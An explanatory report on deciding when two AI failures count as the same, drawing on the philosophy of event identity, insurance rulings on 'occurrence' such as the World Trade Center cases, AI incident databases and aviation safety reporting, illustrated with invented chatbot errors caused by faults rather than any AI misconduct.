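# Deciding When Two AI Failures Count as the Same Failure

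## What "the same failure" can mean

Companies, regulators and researchers count the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, much as aviation authorities count accidents and security teams list software vulnerabilities. Anyone who counts failures must first decide which ones are the same. An invented example shows how many ways there are to decide this.

An online furniture shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions by looking up passages in a collection of company documents. The shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 14 and publishes a new policy page, but the old page stays in the collection. A customer in Leeds asks how long she has to return a sofa, and the chatbot answers 60 days. Three days later, a customer in Cork gets the same answer about a table. Both buy and try to return the goods after a month, and the shop refuses. Three newspapers then each publish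 an article about both customers. These are three reports of two events, which share one flaw and one failure mechanism.

A report is a document or submission that describes a failure, in this case a newspaper article. An event is a particular occurrence with a time, a place or setting, and participants, so what happened to the Leeds and Cork customers counts as two events. A flaw is a lasting property of a system that can produce failures, here the old page in the document store. A flaw that violates security is called a vulnerability. A failure mechanism is the causal process that leads to a failure, and many events and systems may share it. In the shop's case, the mechanism is that a chatbot composes its answer from a document that its owner has replaced elsewhere but never removed.

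Databases add another object, the record, which is the entry for what a database treats as one event or one vulnerability. A database could put the two customers' cases in one record, two records or none, and the facts about their sofa and table would stay the same.

### Particular happenings and kinds of happening

The word "failure" can refer to what philosophers call a token or to what they call a type. A token is a particular thing or event, and a type is a kind that may have many tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the terms with a note to a child that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four words if we count tokens and two if we count types, and both counts are right. C. S. Peirce, who coined the terms in 1906, described a token event as one "which happens once and whose identity is limited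 to that one happening". By that standard the chatbot had two failures, but it is equally true that it had one failure that occurred twice.

Liebesman imagines a variant of English with one noun for word types and another for word tokens, whose speakers would never find "word" ambiguous. Separate terms can remove the same ambiguity from "failure" if we use "event" for tokens and "failure mechanism" for types.

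Anyone counting types must also decide how broad a type should be. Three Honda Civics are three cars, one model and one make. Liebesman observes that ordinary talk seems to allow types of almost anything. The two refund conversations belong to the type "answer taken from a superseded document" and also to the much wider type "false statement by a chatbot". The shop can learn nothing about its document store from most members of the wider type. A count of mechanisms means little until the person counting has stated how narrowly they define each one.

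Flaws fit the type-token distinction less neatly. The old page is a particular thing in one shop's system, so it is also a token, though a lasting one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the rulebook for the main public list of software vulnerabilities, similarly defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". The weakness is the type, and the vulnerability is the token. The Leeds and Cork events are effects of the old page, not instances of it. Descriptions of two events are enough to establish that they are of one kind, but establishing that they come from one flaw requires evidence about the inside of the system, which a newspaper article may well lack.

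### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives engineers separate definitions for failure, error and fault, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This report uses "flaw" to mean a fault that is inside the system and lasts.

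In the shop's case, the old page is the fault, and it lies dormant while customers ask about opening hours. The Leeds customer's question activates it. The lookup software fetches the old page, and the figure of 60 days enters the text the chatbot uses to write its reply. That wrong figure, still inside the system, is the error. It becomes a failure when it reaches the customer's screen. If a final check had compared the reply with current policy and blocked it, there would have been an error but no failure. The fault then goes dormant again until Thursday. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most internal faults cycle between the dormant and active states, so a single flaw can cause many events.

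Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if an engineer can reproduce its activation, and elusive if the activation conditions are too intricate for that. Faults in a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random can easily be elusive. An engineer might repeat the Leeds question word for word, get the right answer and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fix.

The chain also extends in both directions. When one component fails, its failure acts as a fault in whatever depends on it. Avižienis and colleagues count people among the systems that can depend on one another, so the false reply is a fault in the customer's planning. Earlier in the chain, the old page is still there because whatever procedure should have deleted it failed. One investigator might name the page as the fault, another the missing deletion step, and a third the lookup software that ignores the dates on documents.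 This is why the definition includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized". Somebody has to decide where to stop tracing the chain, and the number of flaws depends on that decision.

The number of events is also open to argument. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as the transition from correct to incorrect service, and an outage as the period of incorrect service that follows. On a strict reading, the shop could be said to have had one failure, when the chatbot first gave out the old rule, with both customers affected during the single outage that followed. Counting two failures, as people ordinarily would, means treating each customer's loss as a separate event, and philosophers' theories of event identity bear directly on that choice.

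Two failures can match at one level of the chain and differ at another. The table compares the Leeds customer's failure with four others, all invented.

| The other failure | Looks the same to the customer? | Same event? | Same flaw? | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's chatbot gives the Cork customer the 60-day rule from the old page | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A rival shop's chatbot gives a 60-day rule from that shop's own outdated page | Yes | No | No | Yes |
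| The first shop's chatbot makes up a 60-day rule for gift cards, which no document contains | Yes | No | No | No |
| The first shop's chatbot quotes an old delivery charge, also from the old page | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The gift-card answer and the delivery charge would both mislead anyone who sorts failures by appearance. The gift-card answer looks like the same problem, but deleting the old page would not stop it, while the delivery charge looks like a separate problem that the deletion would fix. Avižienis and colleagues say that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors and independent faults distinct ones, but that both rules have exceptions, so resemblance is evidence of a shared flaw but is sometimes misleading.

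An event can also have more than one flaw behind it. If the shop had installed a check on refund answers and the check was broken, the Leeds failure would have required both the old page and the broken check. Avižienis and colleagues note that later examination often traces a system failure to several coexisting faults, so a list of flaws can be longer than the list of events it explains.

### What each count is good for

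The number of reports measures how much attention a failure received. If a news agency had picked up the refund story, thirty papers might have carried it, and the customers would have been no worse off. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) keeps only one article for each entry in a database, so that a much-reported incident counts no more than an obscure one. When people report on themselves, the count also depends on how willing they are to do it. Pilots who file with NASA's reporting system, for instance, gain some protection from fines and action against their licences.

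Harm happens in individual events. If one flaw causes two customers to lose money, counting flaws would hide the second loss. The number of events is still only a rough measure of harm, because one event may cost a customer the price of a table and another may injure fifty people.

Repairs fix flaws, so deleting the shop's old page solves both customers' problem for everyone who asks later, whether two people or two thousand had already received the wrong answer. A flaw may have caused no events at all, perhaps only because nobody has yet asked the question that triggers it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a web server, where an exposure of private data is an event and a known vulnerability in the software is a risk that should be acted on without waiting for an exposure.

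To prevent similar failures, people need to know the mechanism that produces them. Deleting the shop's outdated page doesn't help the rival shop, whose own outdated page is a separate flaw. A warning that chatbots answer from outdated documents might help both shops, as well as shops that haven't yet installed a chatbot. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish fault removal, which reduces the faults already in a system, from fault prevention, which keeps new ones out. They write that one way to prevent faults is to record those found in finished products and change the development process that allowed them. To do that, someone has to notice that several recorded faults arose in the same way.

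Counting flaws and counting the people they affect can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. For example, one chatbot might have a single flaw that misleads 500 customers, while another, used equally often, has five flaws that each mislead one customer. The first has done more harm, but the second has more flaws to fix. Neither ranking is wrong, and the choice of what to count affects rates and trends in the same way.

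### The systems that keep the records

Most of the rules and cases below come from five record-keeping systems, and one record stands for something different in each.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program catalogues publicly disclosed cybersecurity vulnerabilities. According to the program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability has one record, and organisations around the world, many of them makers of the affected products, assign it a public identifier called a CVE ID. Two people who use the same ID can be confident that they mean the same vulnerability.

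Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected voluntary, confidential reports of unsafe occurrences and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. NASA runs the system and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, funds it, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. ASRS analysts combine multiple reports of the same event into one record. The *ASRS Program Briefing* places this step early in the process, before the detailed analysis.

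The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020 and collects news articles, court filings and other public documents about harm and near harm in which an AI system played a part. Each record is an incident ID, which *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls "the database's normalized account of an event", with the documents attached as reports. The founders took aviation as a model, but the database uses the word "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident and one that burns them is an accident, whereas an AI incident includes the harm itself.

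The AIAAIC Repository covers controversies as well as incidents around AI, algorithms and automation, so a record there does not have to describe a single event. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an open public-interest resource, independent of government and industry.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically finds cases in world news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the raw material as "clusters of news articles reporting on the same happening". Language models then classify these as incidents if harm occurred, or hazards if it plausibly could.

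*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a database of failures by AI agents, lists a different unit for each of the three AI collections: an incident linked to public reports for the AIID, clustered news for the OECD, and an incident or controversy for AIAAIC. In practice, the units are even looser. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD monitor includes both composite narratives and discrete incidents, and that the AIID occasionally gives one title to a cluster of related events when the press covers them as one unfolding story.

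People who keep such records can miss a merge, which leaves two records for one event or flaw, or make a wrong merge, which leaves one record for two. Missed merges are common enough that researchers who pool databases have to plan for them. *When AI Fails* combines entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and warns that the same incident may appear in more than one of them and occasionally twice in the same one.

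A wrong merge is harder to correct than a missed one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools the same three databases, uses a language model to group its records and instructs it to keep uncertain matches separate, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". A later reader can find a duplicate by comparing two records, but can find an erased incident only by going back to the reports and noticing that they describe two different incidents.

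That is a good reason to be cautious about merging records when counting events. It matters less when looking for a recurring flaw, because two separate records of the same flaw can each look like a one-off. Whether a merge is wrong also depends on whether each record represents an event or a flaw. If the Leeds and Cork customers share one record, a database of events is missing a customer, but a list of flaws has the correct count.

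## When two happenings are one event

Philosophers have looked for a general rule of the form "x and y are the same event if and only if …" to settle cases like that of the furniture shop's two customers. Donald Davidson, W. V. Quine and Jaegwon Kim each proposed a different one.

### Three tests of sameness

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints a paper of 1969 in which he proposed that events are the same if and only if they have exactly the same causes and exactly the same effects. In symbols:

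x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z).

Davidson had considered using place and time instead of causes and effects, but doubted that they were enough. Suppose a metal ball grows warmer during the same minute that it rotates through 35 degrees. The warming and the rotation happen in the same place at the same time, yet they seem to be two changes. If a flame warms the ball and a hand turns it, the changes have different causes, so by the causal test they are two events. The test can also show that two descriptions refer to one event. Davidson thought the best evidence that someone's pain is a particular change in the body would be that both had the same causes and effects.

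Quine, in *Eventos y reificación*, the Spanish version of an essay that appeared in English in 1985, objects that the test is circular. To find out whether x and y have the same causes, we must already be able to tell whether the cause of x is the same event as the cause of y, which is the kind of question the test was meant to answer. Quine grants that this circularity would be harmless in a definition. We can pick out the most typical Yale man by averaging measurements of all Yale men, himself included, because they are already separate people. But if the test is supposed to separate events, it cannot assume that they are already separate. Horsten (2010), in *Impredicative Identity Criteria*, quotes Quine's summary: "We can define impredicatively but we cannot individuate impredicatively." An impredicative definition picks out a thing by referring to a group to which it belongs.

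Davidson accepted the objection and abandoned his test. Horsten thinks he gave in too easily, because a circular test can still be true and informative. For instance, Davidson's test rules out a world that contains just two events with no causal link between them. Both would have the same empty list of causes and effects, so they would have to be one event. Horsten also shows that someone with a complete and correct map of a finite world's causes could work out mechanically which descriptions refer to the same event. That may save the test as metaphysics, but it is of little help to people who keep records of failures. Horsten treats being able to apply a test as a bonus, but record-keepers need a test they can apply, and they don't have a complete map of causes.

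Quine's own rule is that events filling the same portion of space-time are one event. He takes a physical object to be the material content of some portion of space-time, however irregular or scattered, and he treats events the same way. He accepts the odd results. If a ball rotates and warms over the same period, its rotation is its warming, so the rotation heats the surrounding air. If Sebastian chews gum throughout his walk across Bologna and at no other time, his chewing is his walk, so the chewing carries him across the city. Quine considers this harmless because it doesn't imply that chewing moves people about in general.

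Other philosophers find the results of Quine's rule harder to accept. In *Précis of Events and their Names*, Bennett points out that a swim might fill the same zone as the onset of a cold, and the onset could then set a record or be done in backstroke. In *What Events Are*, he describes a cannonball that spins as it flies over a city wall, and finds it plausible that the flight and the spin are two events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the ability to share a location among the differences philosophers have drawn between events and objects. Davidson, however, came to accept Quine's rule, and kept only the distinction between an event and an object. On his view, a wave, which is an object that survives changes, may fill the same region as the heaving of the water it passes through, which is a change.

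According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events*, Kim writes an event as [x, P, t], meaning that object x has property P at time t. The event exists if x has P at t, and two events are the same if and only if they have the same object, property and time. An event can also involve several objects, with a relation between them in place of the single property. On this account, the warming and the rotation count as two events because being warmed and being turned are different properties.

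Critics usually object that Kim ends up with too many events. Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him, and Davidson says that the stabbing was the killing. For Kim, stabbing and killing are different properties, so there were two events. Worse, if Sebastian takes a leisurely stroll, Kim's view seems to count both a stroll and a leisurely stroll. Bennett argues that Kim has counted facts rather than events, because the fact that Sebastian strolled and the fact that he strolled in a leisurely way are both about one stroll.

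Kim's preferred reply was that the two strolls are different but not wholly distinct, since the leisurely stroll includes the stroll much as a table includes its top. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a table has parts its top lacks, whereas the stroll and the leisurely stroll occupy exactly the same region of space and time. Kim's fallback was to say that "leisurely" describes the stroll without creating another event. He disliked this because he wanted events to be what we explain, and we may want to explain why the stroll was leisurely. *Kim on events* (Gozzano, 2015) takes up the fallback as a way to avoid multiplying events.

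These theories differ in how "thick" they take events to be. *Events and Event Talk*, an introduction to the subject, calls an event thick to the extent that it excludes other events from the same place at the same time. Quine's events are as thick as possible, while Kim's are thin enough that any number of them can share a place and time.

### A thousand harmful answers

Suppose a company installs a faulty update to a medical chatbot and removes it an hour later. During that hour, a thousand users ask about a common painkiller, and the chatbot tells each of them once that double the safe dose is harmless.

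By Davidson's original test, the thousand answers are a thousand events, because each has a cause the others lack, that user's question, and its own effects, such as that user's stomach pains. The installation of the update is another event, which helped cause them all. But Davidson would also say that the company did only one harmful thing. He imagines a man who pours poison into a spaceship's water tank on Earth, and a traveller who drinks it on Mars. The man's killing of the traveller is his pouring of the poison, because he did nothing else. Similarly, Davidson says that a billiards shot that sends two balls into two pockets involves several events but one action. So the company's harming of the first user and its harming of the thousandth are the same action, the installation.

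Quine's rule also counts the thousand answers as a thousand events, since they appear on different screens and so fill different regions. But it allows scattered regions, so any combination of the answers, including all of them together, is also one event. Counting every combination would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 events, a number with 302 digits. Davidson likewise accepts events with scattered parts, such as wars and chess tournaments.

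The two rules can give different results when a provider processes several users' questions together on one chip, as providers often do. If we take the whole chip as the region, computing Anna's answer and computing Ben's count as one event under Quine's rule. Under the causal test they are two events, because one leads to Anna's overdose and the other to Ben's.

Under Kim's rule, the number of events depends on what we put in the brackets. If x is a user and P is "receives a harmful answer", there are a thousand events. If x is the chatbot and P is "gives a harmful answer", there may be slightly fewer, because two answers given at exactly the same moment would share an object, property and time, and so count as one event. We can separate them again by making P a relation between the chatbot and a particular user. Kim also counts lasting states as events, so [the chatbot, being faulty, two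 to three o'clock] is a single event.

So all three philosophers can find either a thousand events in that hour or just one. Davidson recognized that this limit is general, writing that events as such allow "individuation without counting". We can ask whether this event is the same as that one, but we can't say how many events have occurred since midnight, any more than we can say how many objects are in a room. To count, we need a narrower sort of thing, such as rings of a bell, eclipses of the moon or performances of an opera. "Harmful answer", "faulty update" and "outage" are such sorts, and each gives a definite number for the hour, but none of the three tests determines which sort to use.

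### One occurrence or two

Insurers and their customers have to decide what counts as one event, because policies commonly limit what the insurer pays per event or occurrence and make the customer bear a deductible for each one. In July 2001, companies led by the developer Larry Silverstein leased the World Trade Center in New York and bought property insurance of about $3.5 billion per occurrence from some two dozen insurers. On 11 September, hijackers flew an airliner into one tower and, sixteen minutes later, another airliner into the other. The leaseholders could collect up to about $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and about $7 billion if they were two.

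Hardly any of the insurers had issued a final policy, so the courts first had to work out what wording each had agreed to. The leaseholders' broker, Willis, had circulated a form called WilProp, which defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". Such losses would be "treated as one occurrence" however long a period or wide an area they covered. A rival form from the insurer Travelers did not define the word.

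In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that three insurers had contracted on WilProp's terms. Under those terms, the attacks were one occurrence as a matter of law, because two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes. The leaseholders relied on *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance* (1959), in which New York's highest court had treated the collapse of two walls in the same rainstorm, less than an hour apart, as two accidents. The Second Circuit did not accept that this liability case fixed the meaning of "occurrence" in a property policy. Where a policy did not define the word, a jury would have to decide what the parties had meant.

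Juries heard the remaining disputes in two trials in 2004. The first jury found that most of the insurers in its trial had agreed to WilProp's wording, including Swiss Re, which had the largest share, about $880 million per occurrence. The second jury considered nine insurers whose terms did not define "occurrence" and found two occurrences, which doubled those insurers' combined maximum from about $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The Second Circuit upheld both verdicts in 2006. The leaseholders could then collect at most about $4.6 billion, and the last insurers settled in 2007, bringing the total close to that amount. The same two crashes therefore counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, and this did not depend on any disagreement about what happened that morning.

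### Events and originating causes

Some insurance policies add together losses from one "event", while others add together losses from one "originating cause". In the leading English case, *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the two phrases differ in meaning. Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". He described a cause as "something altogether less constricted", which could be a continuing state of affairs or even the absence of something happening.

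*Caudle v Sharp* (1995) shows why the difference matters. An underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had taken on 32 contracts without looking into the danger of asbestos claims. The Court of Appeal refused to treat his blind spot as one event behind all 32, because it was a lasting flaw, like the shop's outdated refund page. Such a flaw can be an originating cause but not an event.

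English arbitrators also had to decide whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one event or two under reinsurance contracts. They considered how far the attacks were united in time, place, cause and the intentions of the people responsible, and found two events. The High Court let that finding stand in *Aioi Nissay Dowa v Heraldglen* (2013). The arbitrators' method goes back to an arbitration over three airliners that hijackers blew up in 1970 at Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan. The arbitrator there found one event.

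Policyholders sometimes want their losses counted as one event. Salespeople at the British bank TSB had given about 22,000 people bad advice about pensions, and the bank paid over £125 million in compensation. Its insurance covered only the part of each claim above £1 million, and no single claim exceeded £35,000. TSB therefore needed the claims to count as one, and argued that they all came from its failure to train its staff. In *Lloyds TSB General Insurance v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), the House of Lords rejected the argument. The policy combined claims that resulted from a single act or omission, or a related series of them, and the relevant acts were the separate pieces of bad advice, so the insurers owed nothing. If the policy had instead combined claims with the same originating cause, the failure to train staff might well have counted as that cause.

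The medical chatbot's maker could face either problem. Suppose each of the thousand users loses £500 and the maker has to compensate them all, for a total of £500,000. With a deductible of £10,000 per event, the insurer pays £490,000 if the update is the event, and nothing if each answer is a separate event. With no deductible but a limit of £200,000 per event, the insurer pays £200,000 if the update is the event, and the full £500,000 if each answer is a separate event. Under Lord Mustill's description, the maker has a good argument that the update was an event, because somebody installed it at a particular time and in a particular way. The furniture shop would find that argument harder to make about an old page that nobody had deleted for months, though the page could still be an originating cause.

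Insurers worry more about a failure in one AI model that many of their customers use. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to a thousand or ten thousand losses at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and an insurer that excludes these losses no longer has to decide how many events they count as.

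If several hospitals used the same faulty chatbot, each might make one claim on its own policy, and an insurer covering such failures could pay those claims without deciding how many events there had been. It would need to decide when it passed its combined losses on to a reinsurer, whose contract might pay only above a certain amount per event. Ordinary software has already produced a similar case. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

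### How far the purpose of a count decides

These cases suggest that whether two happenings are one event depends on why someone is counting them. The argument for this needs several premises, some stronger than others.

The argument's first premise is that we always count things of some sort, which Davidson's point about midnight seems enough to establish. Its second premise is that one stretch of history can fall under several sorts that give different numbers, as the hour with the faulty update plainly does.

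A more doubtful premise is that nothing in the happenings themselves makes one sort correct. Kim suggested that the basic kinds of event are best picked out relative to a scientific theory, by the properties that appear in its laws. If so, some ways of dividing up the hour are better than others, whatever anyone wants from the count. For example, the sort "answers that recommend a double dose" could help explain why people fell ill, but "answers to people whose surnames begin with K" could not. This only rules out sorts that explain nothing, though. An engineer explaining the hour has to refer to updates and a doctor has to refer to doses, and no third account ranks one explanation above the other.

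The last premise is that the purpose of the count determines what counts as one event. David Lewis, in *Events*, writes that events "earn their keep in the discussion of other topics", and he sees no guarantee that the same events will suit both a theory of grammar and a theory of causation. Quine similarly says of mountains that we settle where the summit is, and perhaps whether a lesser peak belongs to the same mountain, but leave the edge of the base vague because nothing we care about depends on it. The premise works well for the chatbot. A health authority that wants to know how many people need a warning should count answers, and an engineer who wants to know how often the company's testing lets a bad update through should count updates.

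Considering the purpose of the count works less well for the World Trade Center. Everyone was counting for the same purpose, to find out what the insurers owed, but they still disagreed about the number of events. WilProp's definition settled it for some of the insurers. A purpose can narrow down which sorts to count by, but a written rule may be needed to decide between those that remain.

The sort of thing people count varies with their purpose, but it would be misleading to say that identity itself varies. Anna's answer and Ben's answer are two answers even if an insurer adds up the losses from both. WilProp's phrase "treated as one occurrence" is accurate because two things can be treated as one for payment without being one.

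Once someone has chosen a sort of event to count, the facts determine the number. If the sort is "harmful answers between two and three o'clock", there were a thousand, and the chatbot's maker can't reduce that by having different aims. This partly answers the objection that every count is arbitrary because the maker will report one incident, a rival will report a thousand, and each will name a purpose that suits its number.

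The objection is much stronger when people choose which sort of thing to count after they know how the choice will affect them. The leaseholders and insurers in New York did this with a word that many of their contracts left undefined, and a jury had to settle the dispute. Judges could decide the matter without a jury for the three insurers bound by a definition. Definitions don't remove every doubt, as the different findings on Dawson's Field and the twin towers show. But if a company had committed to counting harmful answers before it installed the update, it could not switch at three o'clock to counting updates.

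## Matching reports to one event in aviation and road safety

Governments agreed on a definition of an aircraft accident well before most of the crashes they now apply it to. The definition comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, and appears in Annex 13 to its founding treaty. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes it in a position paper, *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), and the British government's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) uses nearly the same wording.

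An accident is an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft that falls within a set period and has one of a few outcomes. For a manned aircraft, the period starts when anyone boards intending to fly and ends when everyone who boarded for that purpose has got off. For a drone, it runs from when the aircraft is ready to move for flight until it has come to rest and its main propulsion system is off. Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau lists the outcomes: someone dies or is seriously injured from being in the aircraft, from touching any part of it (even a part that has come off) or from its jet blast; the aircraft suffers certain kinds of damage or structural failure; or the aircraft goes missing or is completely inaccessible.

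These conditions settle many cases. A mechanic who falls off a wing in a hangar has not been in an aircraft accident, because nobody had boarded the aircraft to fly. If one jolt of turbulence breaks five passengers' legs, that is one accident, because an accident is defined as an occurrence, not an injury. Crashes of separate flights are separate accidents even if they share a mechanism, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 did.

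Less serious occurrences count only as incidents, so identical faults can be classified differently. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine that fails during take-off. In a modern passenger jet, this should not lead to an accident if the pilot responds quickly and correctly, so the pilot's response may determine whether the engine failure appears in the accident statistics.

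The definition leaves other cases unresolved. Suppose a flight hits turbulence twice, an hour apart, and a passenger breaks a leg each time. Both injuries fall within the same period, but whether they belong to one occurrence or two depends on what "occurrence" means, which the courts had so much trouble deciding after the attacks on the World Trade Center.

A collision between two airliners raises a similar question, because the definition refers to the operation of "an aircraft". The National Research Council describes the fatal accident rate as the rate at which aircraft are involved in fatal accidents, but gives its usual unit as fatal accidents per 100,000 flights. These two rates can differ. If a country's only fatal accident in a year of 200,000 flights is a collision between two of them, it has 0.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 flights, but 1 aircraft per 100,000 flights was in a fatal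 accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident database allows either count, because it records a collision as one event and lists each aircraft under it.

### How NASA joins confidential reports

Investigators rarely have to ask whether two reports describe the same crash, because the wreckage of one crash is hard to mistake for that of another. Matching is harder for the far more common events that leave no wreckage, such as a wrong turn on a taxiway or two aircraft passing too close together. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) could receive separate reports of one near miss from all four pilots and the controller.

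According to NASA's briefing on the reporting system, an incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United had shared it only within the company. Partly in response, the government started a reporting programme the following May, and NASA took over handling the reports in 1976 because it has no power to punish anyone.

A report reaches ASRS on paper, through a website or from an airline's own safety programme. Staff stamp it with the date and time of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They put it in a broad category and decide how much further work it needs. If it describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, such as a defective navigation aid, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to act.

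During this first sorting, the analysts join reports of the same event, and NASA's briefing mentions no formula for doing this. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and at this stage they still have the details that identify the people involved. They also need judgement, because witnesses can disagree about basic facts. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. Two pilots in the same cockpit could therefore report drops of 300 and 900 feet.

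An analyst then examines some reports in detail, codes them using a standard list of categories, and may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and address, as proof of filing. Pilots need that proof to claim protection from penalties, which covers only inadvertent violations reported within ten days. After a final check of the coding, NASA adds the record to the public database and destroys the original paper and electronic reports.

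ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month (408 per working day). The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a month for the first part of 2025. A recent issue of *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the programme, gives a total of over 2.3 million since the programme began.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which serves charter airlines, runs its own voluntary reporting programme. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports of 1,458 events, or about 1.4 reports per event. Counting each report as a separate event would overstate the number of events by 43 per cent. The ratio may be quite different for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since its reporters come from the whole of US aviation.

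Destroying the originals makes a mistaken match hard to correct. Suppose two crews report near misses at the same airport on the same evening, and an analyst merges the reports as one event. A colleague who later suspects a mistake can't look up the flights or call the crews, because NASA no longer knows who they were. A missed merge is hard to repair for the same reason. The public database keeps the reporters' own accounts, without identifying details, so a careful reader might notice that two narratives in one record don't fit together, but would have little else to confirm the suspicion.

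NASA does not keep the original reports, which makes its matches harder to check but protects the people who report. If it kept them, pilots might be less willing to describe their own mistakes, which would leave fewer reports to match. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that nobody verifies or validates the reports, so joining them matters more. When two people independently describe the same event, each account provides some check on the other.

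The system's operators warn against using its reports to estimate how often events happen. According to NASA, near midair collisions may seem more common in one area than another only because airmen there know the programme better and are more inclined to report. The FAA considers the data very effective for identifying hazards, but advises more broadly against using them to determine distributions or trends. For example, intake fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic had greatly reduced air traffic.

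NASA does think the data establish a minimum, because the number of reports about a type of event is a "lower measure" of how many such events occur. This is strictly true only after duplicate reports are removed. If both crews report every near miss, ten reports may describe only five events. In practice, the minimum is unlikely to be too high because so many events probably go unreported, but counting joined records gives a safer minimum than counting reports.

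### Asking pilots what happened to them

NASA tried to obtain proper rates by surveying a sample of pilots instead of waiting for volunteers to report. In the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), interviewers telephoned pilots and asked how many times they had experienced various events over a recent period, typically 60 days. They also asked how many hours and flight legs the pilots had flown, where a leg is one take-off and landing. If the sampled pilots reported d events over m legs, the estimated rate was d/m events per leg.

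To choose the events, the designers consulted ASRS analysts and held group discussions with 37 airline pilots in 1998. They looked for events serious enough to reveal something about safety but common enough to turn up in a survey. They planned to keep asking pilots the main questions for years, so that changes in the rates would show whether new equipment and procedures were working.

A committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the survey's results in 2009 and found many of the numbers implausible. Its chapter *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* reports that 161 pilots claimed 541 landings without clearance at airports with a working control tower. Four of those pilots accounted for 363 of the landings, about two-thirds of the total, and one of the four claimed 303 despite having flown fewer than 14 legs in the period. Similarly, 11 pilots accounted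 for 338 of the 350 reported cases of going off the edge of a runway.

The committee couldn't tell whether the pilots had given wrong answers or someone had mistyped them. It also found a suspicious number of answers ending in 0 or 5, which happens when people estimate instead of remembering. Asking pilots to consult their logbooks might have helped.

Pilots and regulators could also mean different things by the same words. A pilot may report an engine failure based on signs in the cockpit, when a later inspection would show that only an accessory had failed. The survey team compared its figures with the FAA's and inferred that the FAA was under-reporting engine failures. The National Research Council objected that the pilots were probably using a broader definition, which would produce a higher rate even if both sources were accurate.

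The survey could also count one event more than once. Its questions concerned aircraft "on which you were a crewmember", so a captain and a first officer who were both in the sample could each report the same engine shutdown. Most answers were only numbers, with no flight or date to match them by, so adding them up does not give the number of events.

Double counting may not change the event rate, because both pilots also report the flight. Suppose there are 2,000 flights with two pilots each and 50 events, and every pilot takes part in the survey. The pilots report 100 events and 4,000 flights in total, which gives the correct rate of 2.5 events per 100 flights.

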